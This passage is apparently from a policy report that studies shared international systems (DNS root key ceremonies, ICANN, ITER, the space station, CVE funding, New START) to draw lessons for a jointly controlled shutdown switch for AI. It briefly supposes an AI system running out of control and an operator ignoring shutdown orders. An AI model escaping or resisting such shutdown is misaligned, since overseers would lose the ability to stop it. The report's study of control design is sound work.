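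ICANN can therefore use the key without the officers' consent, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed, because it would have to damage the boxes and break the seals, and the officers would want to know why. Like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, the boxes delay a determined holder but don't stop one. ICANN also chooses the officers, which makes them less independent than members of a shared system might want. If most of ICANN's senior staff conspired, the best protection would be somebody noticing and speaking up.

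The witnesses also have to trust the makers of the modules, because they cannot see whether a module generates weak keys or secretly keeps a copy. In the warhead inspections described earlier, inspectors could take a randomly chosen device home and dismantle it. Witnesses at a ceremony can check a module's serial number and seals, but those checks would not reveal a flaw that the manufacturer built in before sealing it. The older modules were certified under an American government standard, which gives some reassurance, but less to people who distrust that government.

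Both sites are in the United States, and the officer who wrote for APNIC worries that its government could keep foreign volunteers out. The officer asks whether ICANN should add a site near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. ICANN's contract with PTI is an obstacle because it ties the work to the United States. A foreign site would make it harder for one government to block a ceremony, but it would also somewhat increase the risk of wrongful use by giving a second government physical access to a copy of the key.

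### Volunteers in a pandemic

The officers normally fly in from several continents, but in early 2020 the pandemic prevented them from travelling. ICANN had signed keys only up to the end of June, so on 23 April a small group of staff held a ceremony in El Segundo while the officers watched by video. Officers had sent their box keys ahead so that staff could open the boxes. This was better than drilling the boxes open, but it gave the staff physical control of everything that day.

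ICANN also held ceremonies less often. According to IANA's list, the April ceremony produced signatures for three calendar quarters instead of one, and the next, in February 2021, covered three more. ICANN had to keep the unused signatures safe for months, but it didn't have to ask people to travel or suspend the officers' control as often.

A safe lock had also failed once, delaying a ceremony by two days, according to APNIC. Staff had time to deal with it because ceremonies take place every quarter, well before the signatures run out. There would be no such margin with the five-state shutdown switch if nobody used it until an AI system was already out of control. The member states would have to rehearse regularly, and a realistic rehearsal might mean turning off a working data centre.

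Each ceremony ends with a discussion of what went wrong. Some of the resulting changes are tiny, such as a plastic shield that stops anyone from inspecting the contacts on a memory card. The officer regards the role as a responsibility to take pride in, which is probably typical of people who volunteer for it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* states that officers are expected to give feedback and to tell the wider community whether staff conducted the ceremony properly.

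Some of the trusted community representatives have stayed in the job for a long time out of pride. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists Alain Aina of Benin as a crypto officer from 2010 to 2022 and Bevil Wooding of Trinidad and Tobago as the holder of a recovery share since 2010. The list of ceremonies records only four replacements of crypto officers from 2013 to 2021, but ICANN replaced the holders of ten of the 14 posts between August 2022 and November 2025.

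ICANN replaced the departing officers one or two at a time, usually during an ordinary ceremony. So many departures in three years could have been a serious problem if it had waited until only two officers were left at a site. It also keeps a reserve, currently 12 volunteers, seven of whom joined in 2025. Five of the 12 are from the United States, so the reserve is less international than the officers of 2010 were. If the operators of a shared system appoint all its keyholders in the same year, they should expect many of them to leave at around the same time.

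### Changing the key

Replacing the key-signing key is harder than using it, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new one. ICANN doesn't run these resolvers and has no complete list of them. The root's operators therefore publish the new key in the root zone long before using it, and sign it with the old key so that resolvers can verify it. Under a standard described in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), a resolver can start to trust the new key automatically after receiving it for at least 30 days. The delay gives the operators time to notice and withdraw a key added by a thief.

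A key is supposed to last about five years, but the first two each lasted about eight.

| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| New key generated | October 2016 | April 2024 |
| Originally planned switch | October 2017 | 2021 |
| Actual switch | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Old key revoked | January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |

In 2017, a new feature in resolver software let resolvers report which root keys they trusted, and some reported only the old key. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) describes how the organization postponed the switch to a new key by a year because it could not explain these reports. Researchers later traced many of them to one VPN application (a program that routes a user's traffic through another network) with the old key built in. The delay may have been unnecessary, but ICANN had no good way of knowing that. Waiting carried little risk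 because there was no sign that anyone had stolen the old key.

The switch itself went well. Four days later, ICANN reported in *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) that it had found no significant number of users with lasting problems, and nothing close to its agreed threshold for going back to the old key. In a reply under the same title on the same mailing list, Kumari (2018) admitted that the switch had gone "much much much better" than he had predicted.

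ICANN was judging its own work, but the other evidence mostly supports its judgment. Arends, in *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, counted fewer than ten reports of trouble on social media and technical forums. The change may also have caused two outages at internet providers, in Ireland and Vermont. CircleID's *Recognizing Lessons Learned From the First DNSSEC Key Rollover* (2019) introduces a longer study by researchers who included two Verisign employees. They found no major problems for users during the switch. The strangest effect came three months later, when ICANN revoked the old key and some resolvers began flooding the root servers with requests for the root's keys.

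The second change took much longer to arrange, as a presentation from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, shows. ICANN had been preparing for a switch in 2021, but the officers could not travel in 2020 or 2021. After ceremonies returned to normal, ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the security modules were reaching the end of their life. It generated the present key on new modules in 2024. ICANN could not have prevented this delay by managing the old modules carefully, because it depended on a product that it did not make.

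ICANN began to sign with the new key on 11 October 2026, 21 months after the key was added to the root zone. In July, ICANN had reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports already trusted the key. This was encouraging, but the figure might not include a home router that sends its queries through another company's resolver.

Some routers were unprepared. *ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a test of an ASUS router the day after the switch. The router's latest firmware was less than two months old but still contained only the old key. Reddit's main page loaded, but the router rejected the addresses of its image servers. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers resolved the same names, and so did the router when Niiranen told it to skip the signature check for a query. Volunteers who write alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added the new key in February.

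*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief from the first days of the switch, reported that no large outages were known. However, it cited an administrator who said that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system had stopped delivering email. On 15 October, ICANN announced that it had completed the switch as planned and was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

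The second switch therefore succeeded, with scattered failures in equipment that its makers or owners had not updated. ICANN could warn ASUS but could not update the company's routers, and an owner whose websites stop loading has a reason to turn off the signature check. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027, the step that caused the flood of requests last time, and plans to start deleting it from the modules in April. It has also consulted on using a different signature algorithm for the next key (*Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover*, 2026).

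### The end of American stewardship

The ceremonies protect the key, but they do not determine what goes into the root zone. Until 2016, ICANN ran IANA under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve each change to the zone before Verisign made it. In theory, the US government could have refused to let a country change who ran its own domain.

In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role if the internet's users, companies and engineers could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. The contract expired at the end of September 2016.

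Senator Ted Cruz led the opposition in Congress, arguing that the transfer would give Russia, China and Iran more power over what people could say online. Four American states sued to stop it, arguing partly that the government was giving away public property without Congress's approval, but a judge refused to intervene. Other governments, including Russia's, complained that the United States was giving up too little, because ICANN would still be a Californian organisation under American law.

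Cruz's fear has not come true. Governments advise ICANN's board but have no votes on it, and ICANN does not control what websites publish. A better objection was that changes to the root would no longer need an outsider's approval. ICANN's community groups gained the powers to remove its directors and reject its budgets, but they can normally use them only after something has gone wrong.

The transfer also created a committee to review proposed changes to the root's architecture. The committee does not approve routine edits, such as a new server for .jp. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which helps oversee the internet's technical standards, names one of the committee's members on behalf of the engineers who write those standards.

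The foreign critics were right that American law still mattered. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea had asked American courts to make ICANN hand over those countries' domains. In August 2016 an appeals court refused, mainly because this would harm other people who relied on the domains and on the system, but it did not rule out such seizures.

### A request from Ukraine

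On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su and shut down the root servers in Russia. It also asked for help revoking the certificates that let browsers recognise genuine Russian websites. Ukraine argued that Russia was using the internet for propaganda and cyberattacks.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, expressed sympathy but refused within days. He said that ICANN had no power over the certificates, that independent organisations ran most of the root servers, and that global policies did not let ICANN disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. ICANN's job was to keep the internet working, regardless of provocation. Disconnecting Russian sites would also have made it harder for Russians to find information from outside the government, and for outsiders to reach Russians who opposed the war.

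This answer included both technical limits and limits on ICANN's authority. ICANN had no way to revoke a certificate. It was not allowed to delete .ru, but the deletion was technically possible because IANA prepares changes to the root zone and Verisign makes them. As resolvers' stored copies expired, people in most of the world would have lost access to websites and email addresses under .ru. The effect might have been smaller inside Russia, because a 2019 law had already provided for a national naming system.

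### Power and permission

A common explanation for the root's success is that people trust its operator, ICANN, because it is allowed to do so little. ICANN keeps a directory, and the rules give it almost no discretion over whether a country deserves to be listed. Its refusal to act against .ru in 2022 supports this view. A government that expected ICANN to take sides in wars would have a strong reason to build a separate root, and Russia's government could see that ICANN had left .ru alone even when much of the world wanted to punish Russia.

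The explanation is incomplete, however, because the power to delete a country's domain is considerable even if the rules forbid using it. In the terms used for the shutdown switch, ICANN and Verisign have much more authority than permission. Before 2016, the American government also had a veto over the root, and the internet still grew from a research network into a global one. Countries may have joined because they expected the United States to show restraint, or because they had no good alternative, so their dependence on the system doesn't necessarily show that they trusted it.

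Other protections make the limits on this permission believable. The root zone is public, so anyone could notice almost at once if a country's domain were missing. Twelve organisations run the root servers, some of them in Europe and Japan, and they could refuse to distribute an outrageous change. Resolver operators can also stop using ICANN's root and trust somebody else's key. This would be disruptive, since the same name might then lead to different places in different countries, but the possibility gives ICANN a strong reason not to provoke them.

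A shutdown switch could use the same hash checks, witnesses and gradual replacement of keyholders. It could not use the same limited permission, because its purpose is to do something drastic to a member that may object. Its members also could not safely let an operator ignore an order as easily as a network can replace its trust anchor, because the operator of a runaway AI system might be the first to ignore one.

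## Building, paying for and maintaining a joint system

The root's crypto officers are unpaid, but most of what a shared system needs, such as buildings, staff and repairs, costs money. The members have to provide that money when they build the system and every year afterwards.

### Free riders and weak links

Suppose ten members share a system. When one member spends 1 on upkeep, every member, including the one that paid, gets a benefit of 0.3. The benefits total 3, so the group gains 2, but the member that paid loses 0.7.

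Suppose ten members share a system, and each unit of upkeep costs 1 and gives every member a benefit of 0.3. If every member pays for one unit, each receives 3, spends 1 and gains 2. A member that stops paying still receives 2.7 from the other nine units and spends nothing, while the others' gain drops to 1.7. Each member therefore does better by not paying, whatever the rest do, but if nobody pays, the system gets no upkeep and everyone gains 0. Benefiting without paying is called free-riding, and this situation is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

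The members can partly overcome this problem in two ways. First, one member may value the system enough to get back 1.2 from every unit it buys, in which case it will pay alone and the other nine will benefit without paying. Second, a few members can agree to pay jointly. Three members who split the cost of a unit get back only 0.9 between them, but four get back 1.2, so each of the four pays 0.25 and receives 0.3. None of the four gains by leaving if the other three would then stop paying. The other six also receive 0.3 and pay nothing, so they have no reason to join.

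This arithmetic assumes that contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they often don't. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides. For example, if any one of five states can order a shutdown, a thief needs only the most carelessly guarded credentials to order one.

Suppose ten members each guard a copy of the same password. Each unit of care costs a member 1, and every member gains 3 for each unit taken by the least careful. If all ten take five units, each ends up with 15 − 5 = 10. A member that cuts back to four saves 1 but loses 3, so nobody gains by free riding. But if one member takes only two units, any care the others take beyond two is wasted. Those who still take five end up with 1, and they would get 4 by cutting back to two. As in the stag hunt, members will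 be careful only if they expect everyone else to be.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that players free-rode least under the weakest-link rule, where only the smallest contribution counted, and most when only the largest counted. However, the players moved in turn and could see earlier contributions, whereas governments usually cannot see how well others guard their secrets.

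When a system is only as secure as its least careful member, more money from the careful members helps only if it reaches the careless one. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one member's costs can benefit everybody, so if ten members each store a shared password, nine might sensibly buy the tenth a better safe. This won't work if the tenth can already afford one but doesn't bother to buy it, or if it refuses to let the others see how it stores the password.

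If a threshold rule requires orders from any three of five states for a shutdown, a thief has to rob three of them, so safety depends on the third least careful state. One careless member can no longer endanger everyone. But the rule also brings back some free-riding, because each member has slightly less reason to be careful when two others would have to fail too.

### ITER: paying in parts

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of heat while using 50 megawatts to heat the fuel, a mix of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. The European Union, as host, bears about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six members bear about 9% each.

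ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, making parts at home and shipping them to France. This discourages free-riding, because the other members would notice a missing magnet. It also makes the project easier to defend in national budgets, since most of the money goes to domestic companies, which learn to make things that few firms could make before. The members share the technology the project generates, so a country that builds cooling equipment can also learn from the work on the magnets.

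ITER has often divided the manufacture of similar parts among countries to give each a share of the work, whereas a single buyer would probably have ordered them from one factory. For the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fuel, Europe is making five of the nine sections and South Korea is making the other four. Each section weighs about 440 tonnes and has to fit its neighbours to within millimetres.

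ITER also credits each member for the parts it supplies at a value the members fixed in advance, whatever the parts end up costing. This protects the other members from one country's cost overruns. But because a member gets no extra credit for extra work, it has a reason to resist design changes that add work, including changes that would help its parts fit the other members' parts.

The schedule follows the weakest-link rule, because the builders cannot finish the machine until the last essential part arrives. If each of seven members independently had an 80% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all of them did would be 21%.

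When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected to start the reactor in 2016 and spend about €5 billion building it. By 2016 they had moved the start to 2025, and in 2024 ITER's management proposed another plan.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Brief low-power test | 2025 | No separate test |
| Start of research with a more complete machine | No direct equivalent | 2034 |
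| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* measures the delay by the first operation in each plan, which moved from 2025 to 2034. ITER objects to this comparison. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, the 2025 test would have used a current of 100,000 amperes in the fuel, while the first research period is meant to reach 15 million. ITER (2024) adds that the old plan needed four more stages of assembly after the test. The fairest measure of the latest delay is probably the four years added to the date for deuterium–tritium fusion, since both plans include that step. But the reactor will start 18 years later than promised in 2006.

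ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, put the extra cost to its central organisation at €5 billion, which the members were still reviewing, according to ITER's *Press conference*. Estimates of the project's total cost can vary widely because each member buys its parts in its own currency, at its own prices, and need not tell the others what it paid. Gizmodo, citing Scientific American, gives a total of over $22 billion, four times the first estimates. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

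Official explanations for ITER's delays have changed over time. A management review in 2013 blamed slow decisions and a central organisation that had too little control over the members' national agencies, which hold most of the money and sign most of the contracts. In slides on the 2024 plan, Becoulet, one of ITER's senior managers, listed late delivery of parts such as the vacuum vessel, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Some sections of the vessel had arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and workers found cracks in nearby cooling pipes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that keeping to the 2025 date would have meant running a machine with known defects.

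It is hard to know how much of this to blame on sharing. The American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* notes that many of ITER's parts are the first of their kind. The United States built its National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory, alone, and also finished it years late and far over budget. But the misfitting parts and the weak central management are both clearly connected to how the members divided the work. Barabaschi began a reform programme in 2022 to improve quality control and reporting.

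Payment in kind has also helped keep the members together. In November 2022, eight months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia shipped ITER a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across. The other members would have needed years to replace it, and Russia would have had little use for it at home.

### The space station's two halves

The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada have shared the International Space Station since 1998. The American and Russian parts depend on each other for basic functions:

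- Russian engines and cargo ships push the station back up as the thin upper atmosphere slows it down. They also move it out of the way of debris and help to turn it.
- The American part has heavy spinning wheels, called gyroscopes, that hold the station steady from day to day without using fuel. Its solar panels supply much of the Russian part's electricity, and it handles most communications.

The station would eventually fall without the Russian engines, while the Russian crew relies on American power and gyroscopes and would otherwise have to shut down much of their equipment and burn far more fuel.

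This dependence helped the partnership survive the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That July, the two space agencies agreed to carry each other's crews, so that each part would always have somebody aboard who could run it even if one country's spacecraft were grounded. An American astronaut flew on a Russian Soyuz capsule in September, and a Russian cosmonaut flew on an American one in October. Russia had announced it would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it confirmed it would stay until 2028.

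Other joint space projects broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Within days, Russia stopped launching its rockets from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana. The European Space Agency later ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover, and had to replace the Russian landing platform and postpone the mission by years. Ending the cooperation delayed those projects, but abandoning the International Space Station could have destroyed it and endangered its crew. Russia stayed partly because of this dependence and partly because it had no other station for its cosmonauts.

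Each side could also use the other's dependence as a threat. In February 2022 the head of the Russian space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, responded to American sanctions by asking who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. The threat was not very credible, because Russians were aboard too and Russia would have lost its only station.

Russia had more success using its position to charge higher prices. After the last space shuttle flight in 2011, the United States could send astronauts to the station only by buying seats on Soyuz. The price of a seat rose from a little over $20 million in the late 2000s to about $90 million by 2020, when the American company SpaceX began carrying crews. Inflation accounts for only a small part of that increase.

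A partner that feels too dependent on another will look for substitutes. American cargo ships raised the International Space Station's orbit in tests in 2022 and 2024. Also in 2024, NASA awarded SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million to build a vehicle to bring the station down safely at the end of its life. Each substitute weakens Russia's ability to make threats, but it also gives the United States less reason to keep Russia in the partnership.

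The members of a shared AI project could adopt this arrangement by having one supply the chips, another the electricity and a third the engineers who maintain the cooling. A partner cannot remove half a space station and run it alone, but trained model weights are easy to copy, and a host that had them might no longer need its partners.

### A catalogue that one government pays for

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly known software flaws individual numbers so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025) describes the confusion before the programme began in 1999. Two security products had different names for one flaw found in 1991, and an official warning listed it together with several others. Experts had to match the descriptions by hand.

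MITRE, an American non-profit company, runs the catalogue. More than 450 organisations, mostly software makers, write the entries, which anybody can use for free. The US government alone has funded the catalogue from the start. The government resembles the member that gets back 1.2 for every 1 it spends, because it has so much software to protect that it gains by paying even if nobody else does.

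On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE database of software vulnerabilities would expire the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the database's website would stay up but receive no new entries (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, extended the contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension was for 11 months, until 16 March 2026, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025).

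CISA's Matt Hartman, in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, blamed contract administration rather than a lack of money and stressed that the service never stopped. That may be true, but it is only partly reassuring because the programme had no reserves, so late paperwork could have stopped it just as a budget cut could.

The scare led others to make backup plans. Some members of the programme's board set up a CVE Foundation to seek funding that did not depend on one government. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched a separate system for identifying flaws, and a private company, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the official supply failed.

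By early 2026 the funding was more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that the programme seemed to have moved from leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. At its January meeting, the CVE Board (2026) was told that there would be no sudden loss of funding in March. One member again asked to see the contract, and the programme's secretariat again said it could not provide it. The board advises, but MITRE makes the final decisions. Without the contract, even the outsiders closest to the programme cannot check how long the money will last or what CISA can demand in return.

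Congress could make the arrangement more permanent. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's role into law and create a 15-member board that would include foreign governments. The House Rules Committee did not select the amendment for a vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). CISA officials saw some benefit in a law but worried that rigid rules would make the programme harder to adapt.

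The workload has grown much faster than the capacity to handle it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another American agency, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries in a separate database. CyberScoop traces that database's problems to early 2024, when its funding ran out and NIST stopped adding this information to many entries. Submissions in 2025 were more than three and a half times those in 2020. NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

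In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to process every vulnerability. It now deals first with those it considers most dangerous, and it moved its backlog of older entries into a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a NIST scientist, said at a conference that the ability to keep up "is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

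Software flaws are still being reported in large numbers, partly because AI has made them easier to find. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports over 67,000 new CVE entries from January to mid-September 2026.

More money for MITRE or NIST would help them handle the volume of entries, but it would do less for the quality, which depends on hundreds of separate organisations. CISA (2025) found that about 80% of the organisations that had recently published an entry included a severity score and the type of flaw, 9.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. Yet Tom Alrich, an expert on software identifiers, told Starks that a growing share of new entries do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form. A company's scanner may then miss the flaw, however well the central database works. This is a mild version of the weakest-link problem, because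 one poor entry harms only the people who use that product.

### Who pays and who decides

CISA wants to keep the catalogue under government leadership. It warns that other arrangements could give donors undue influence, and Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, argues that private companies would put their shareholders ahead of national security. Software makers have an interest in publishing fewer of their own flaws. But a sole government funder has influence too, and some Europeans already dislike relying on one. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes replacing the programme with a global catalogue funded by governments, charities and industry, and giving foreign governments a say in running it.

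Every way of raising money gives some control to those who provide it.

| Source of money | Control it gives payers | If a large payer stops |
|---|---|---|
| One government | The terms of the contract, and the power to end it | The system may stop |
| Assessed dues | Their votes, and the threat to withhold payment | The others pay more or cut services |
| User fees | Little for small users, more for those who could go elsewhere | Income falls |
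| Endowment | The founding rules, but little afterwards | The existing fund still pays out |
| Several operators | Each controls the part it runs | The others continue if they have room |

Assessed dues are compulsory contributions that the members set by a formula. In the ten-member example, a member that stops paying saves 1 and loses 0.3 in benefits, so dues work only if the penalty for not paying is worth more than 0.7. Losing a vote may be too small a penalty. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, because the other members had admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost 22% of its budget, and the United States lost its vote two years later. Intelsat tied votes to investment shares, which gives large payers less reason to withhold money but leaves small payers with little influence.

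User fees suit a system that can turn away people who don't pay. ICANN gets most of its income from fees on domain names, so it does not need an annual grant from any government. CISA insists that CVE data on software flaws stay free, which rules out charging readers. Charging the organisations that write the entries would be worse, because they could save money by reporting fewer flaws. Inspectors monitoring a pause in AI development could not rely on user fees, because they would have no willing customers.

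An endowment protects a system from annual budget fights. Congress gave ITER only about $11 million of the $160 million requested for 2008, a shortfall that an American endowment could have prevented. But a system that costs $20 million a year would need an endowment of about $500 million if its trustees spent 4% of the fund annually. The income would also stay roughly level after inflation, so it would have been little help to NIST when submissions more than tripled in five years. An endowment makes it hard for donors to threaten the system, but it also makes it hard for members to discipline the trustees.

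Having several operators protects a system against the failure of any one payer. If one operator of the internet's root servers runs out of money, the others can keep answering queries because they all distribute the same list. If several operators numbered software flaws independently, defenders would have to match the names by hand again. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore recommends one global list of numbers, with separate national or regional services built on it. The European database already works this way, but it relies on CVE numbers, so somebody would still have to keep issuing them.

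Adding operators is a riskier remedy when a system has broad authority. A second copy of a public catalogue can do little harm, but a second control room for a shutdown switch gives thieves another place to attack. The five states could require both rooms to approve a shutdown, but then a state that stopped paying for one of them could disable the switch.

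## Why agreements and safeguards expire

A shared system can fail even if every member keeps paying, because the agreement behind it may expire or its safeguards may become obsolete. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020. The exchange of information stopped in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

### How New START fell apart

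The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists three main limits. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including any out of service. The negotiators added the last limit so that neither country could leave the treaty and soon put hundreds of spare launchers into service.

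Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The United States and Russia therefore told each other how many warheads each deployed missile carried and where their weapons were, and notified each other of changes. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which helped the Americans track it by satellite. Each side also gave the other recordings of the data its missiles transmitted in flight, from up to five tests a year.

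Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the other's declarations. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, and eight at sites that held only weapons out of service. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, and the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. The covers eased the trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspectors needed only a count. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, inspectors who chose ten missiles at random would have had a 65% chance of picking at least one with extra warheads.

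Covid stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in March 2020. The United States and Russia still exchanged figures on their weapons but could no longer inspect each other's missiles to check them. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed, although inspections had not restarted. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western travel restrictions made it hard for its inspectors to reach America. The original halt was reasonable, but restarting required both governments to cooperate again, and by then Russia had invaded Ukraine. A fixed restart date would at least have forced Russia to refuse earlier and more openly.

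In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, his terms for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms control talks involve Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and test recordings, and the United States responded in kind. Each side now had to use satellites and other intelligence to estimate how many weapons the other had deployed, where they were and when they moved.

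The State Department concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but reported that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Under the old rules, the United States could have compared Russia's declarations with what inspectors found at Russian bases. Without those checks, the United States could not determine whether Russia had exceeded the limit, and even if Russia had complied, it could not easily prove it.

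A party could leave New START on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but the treaty had no clause for suspension. Russia suspended it anyway, which let it drop the checks while still promising to respect the limits. In September 2025 it offered to keep respecting them for a year after the treaty expired, again without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied.

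New START expired on 5 February 2026, so the United States and Russia no longer have a binding limit from which to predict the size of each other's nuclear forces. The treaty had also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. Satellites are now the best remaining source of information about those forces, but they no longer have the treaty's legal protection.

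The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed nuclear arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 weapons for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Adding warheads to its land-based missiles would take longer and yield at most another 400. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Satellites would have trouble detecting much of this expansion because the extra warheads would be inside existing missiles. The Federation thinks a maximum expansion is highly unlikely, but planners who can't see inside the other side's missiles have reason to prepare for one.

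Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that also includes China and covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

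On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out. President Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates, which is a mildly hopeful sign.

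A replacement may be harder to arrange than an extension would have been. The American agencies that would negotiate and monitor a new treaty have lost funding. The Federation also considers it implausible that the three countries will admit one another's inspectors soon, and suggests that they cooperate to make satellite monitoring easier. Satellites could be used to count launchers and bombers, but probably not the warheads on each missile, so verification would be roughly what it was under SALT I in 1972.

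### How hard it should be to leave

A state is more willing to join an agreement that it can leave, but its partners can rely less on such an agreement. Suppose state A expects to gain 10 by joining a shared system, but sees a 20% chance that circumstances will change and it will lose 60 if it has to stay. State B gains 10 as long as A stays. If A leaves without warning, B loses 50, because it has closed a laboratory that it now needs.

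| Exit rule | A's loss if circumstances change | B's loss if A leaves | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 60 | A cannot leave | −4 | 10 |
| Immediate exit | 10 | 50 | 6 | −2 |
| Exit after long notice | 30 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

A will not join an agreement it can never leave, and B will not join one that A can leave at once. A long notice period satisfies both because A can still leave and B has time to rebuild. If B needed so much time that waiting cost A more than 40, A would again refuse to join.

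*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of past treaties and shows that they have struck this balance in different ways.

| Treaty | Terms of exit | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months' notice, for extraordinary events | North Korea announced its exit in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
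| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three. A state that cites extraordinary events normally decides for itself whether they qualify, so these withdrawal clauses mainly require it to give its reasons and wait.

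Leaving out the exit clause makes withdrawal harder, at least in law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a legal ban deters a state only as much as the penalty for ignoring it does. Finke considers an agreement in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power used to train any one AI model but cannot shut down one another's data centres. The main penalty for breaking it would be a damaged reputation, and Finke argues that a state that feels trapped is more likely to break it.

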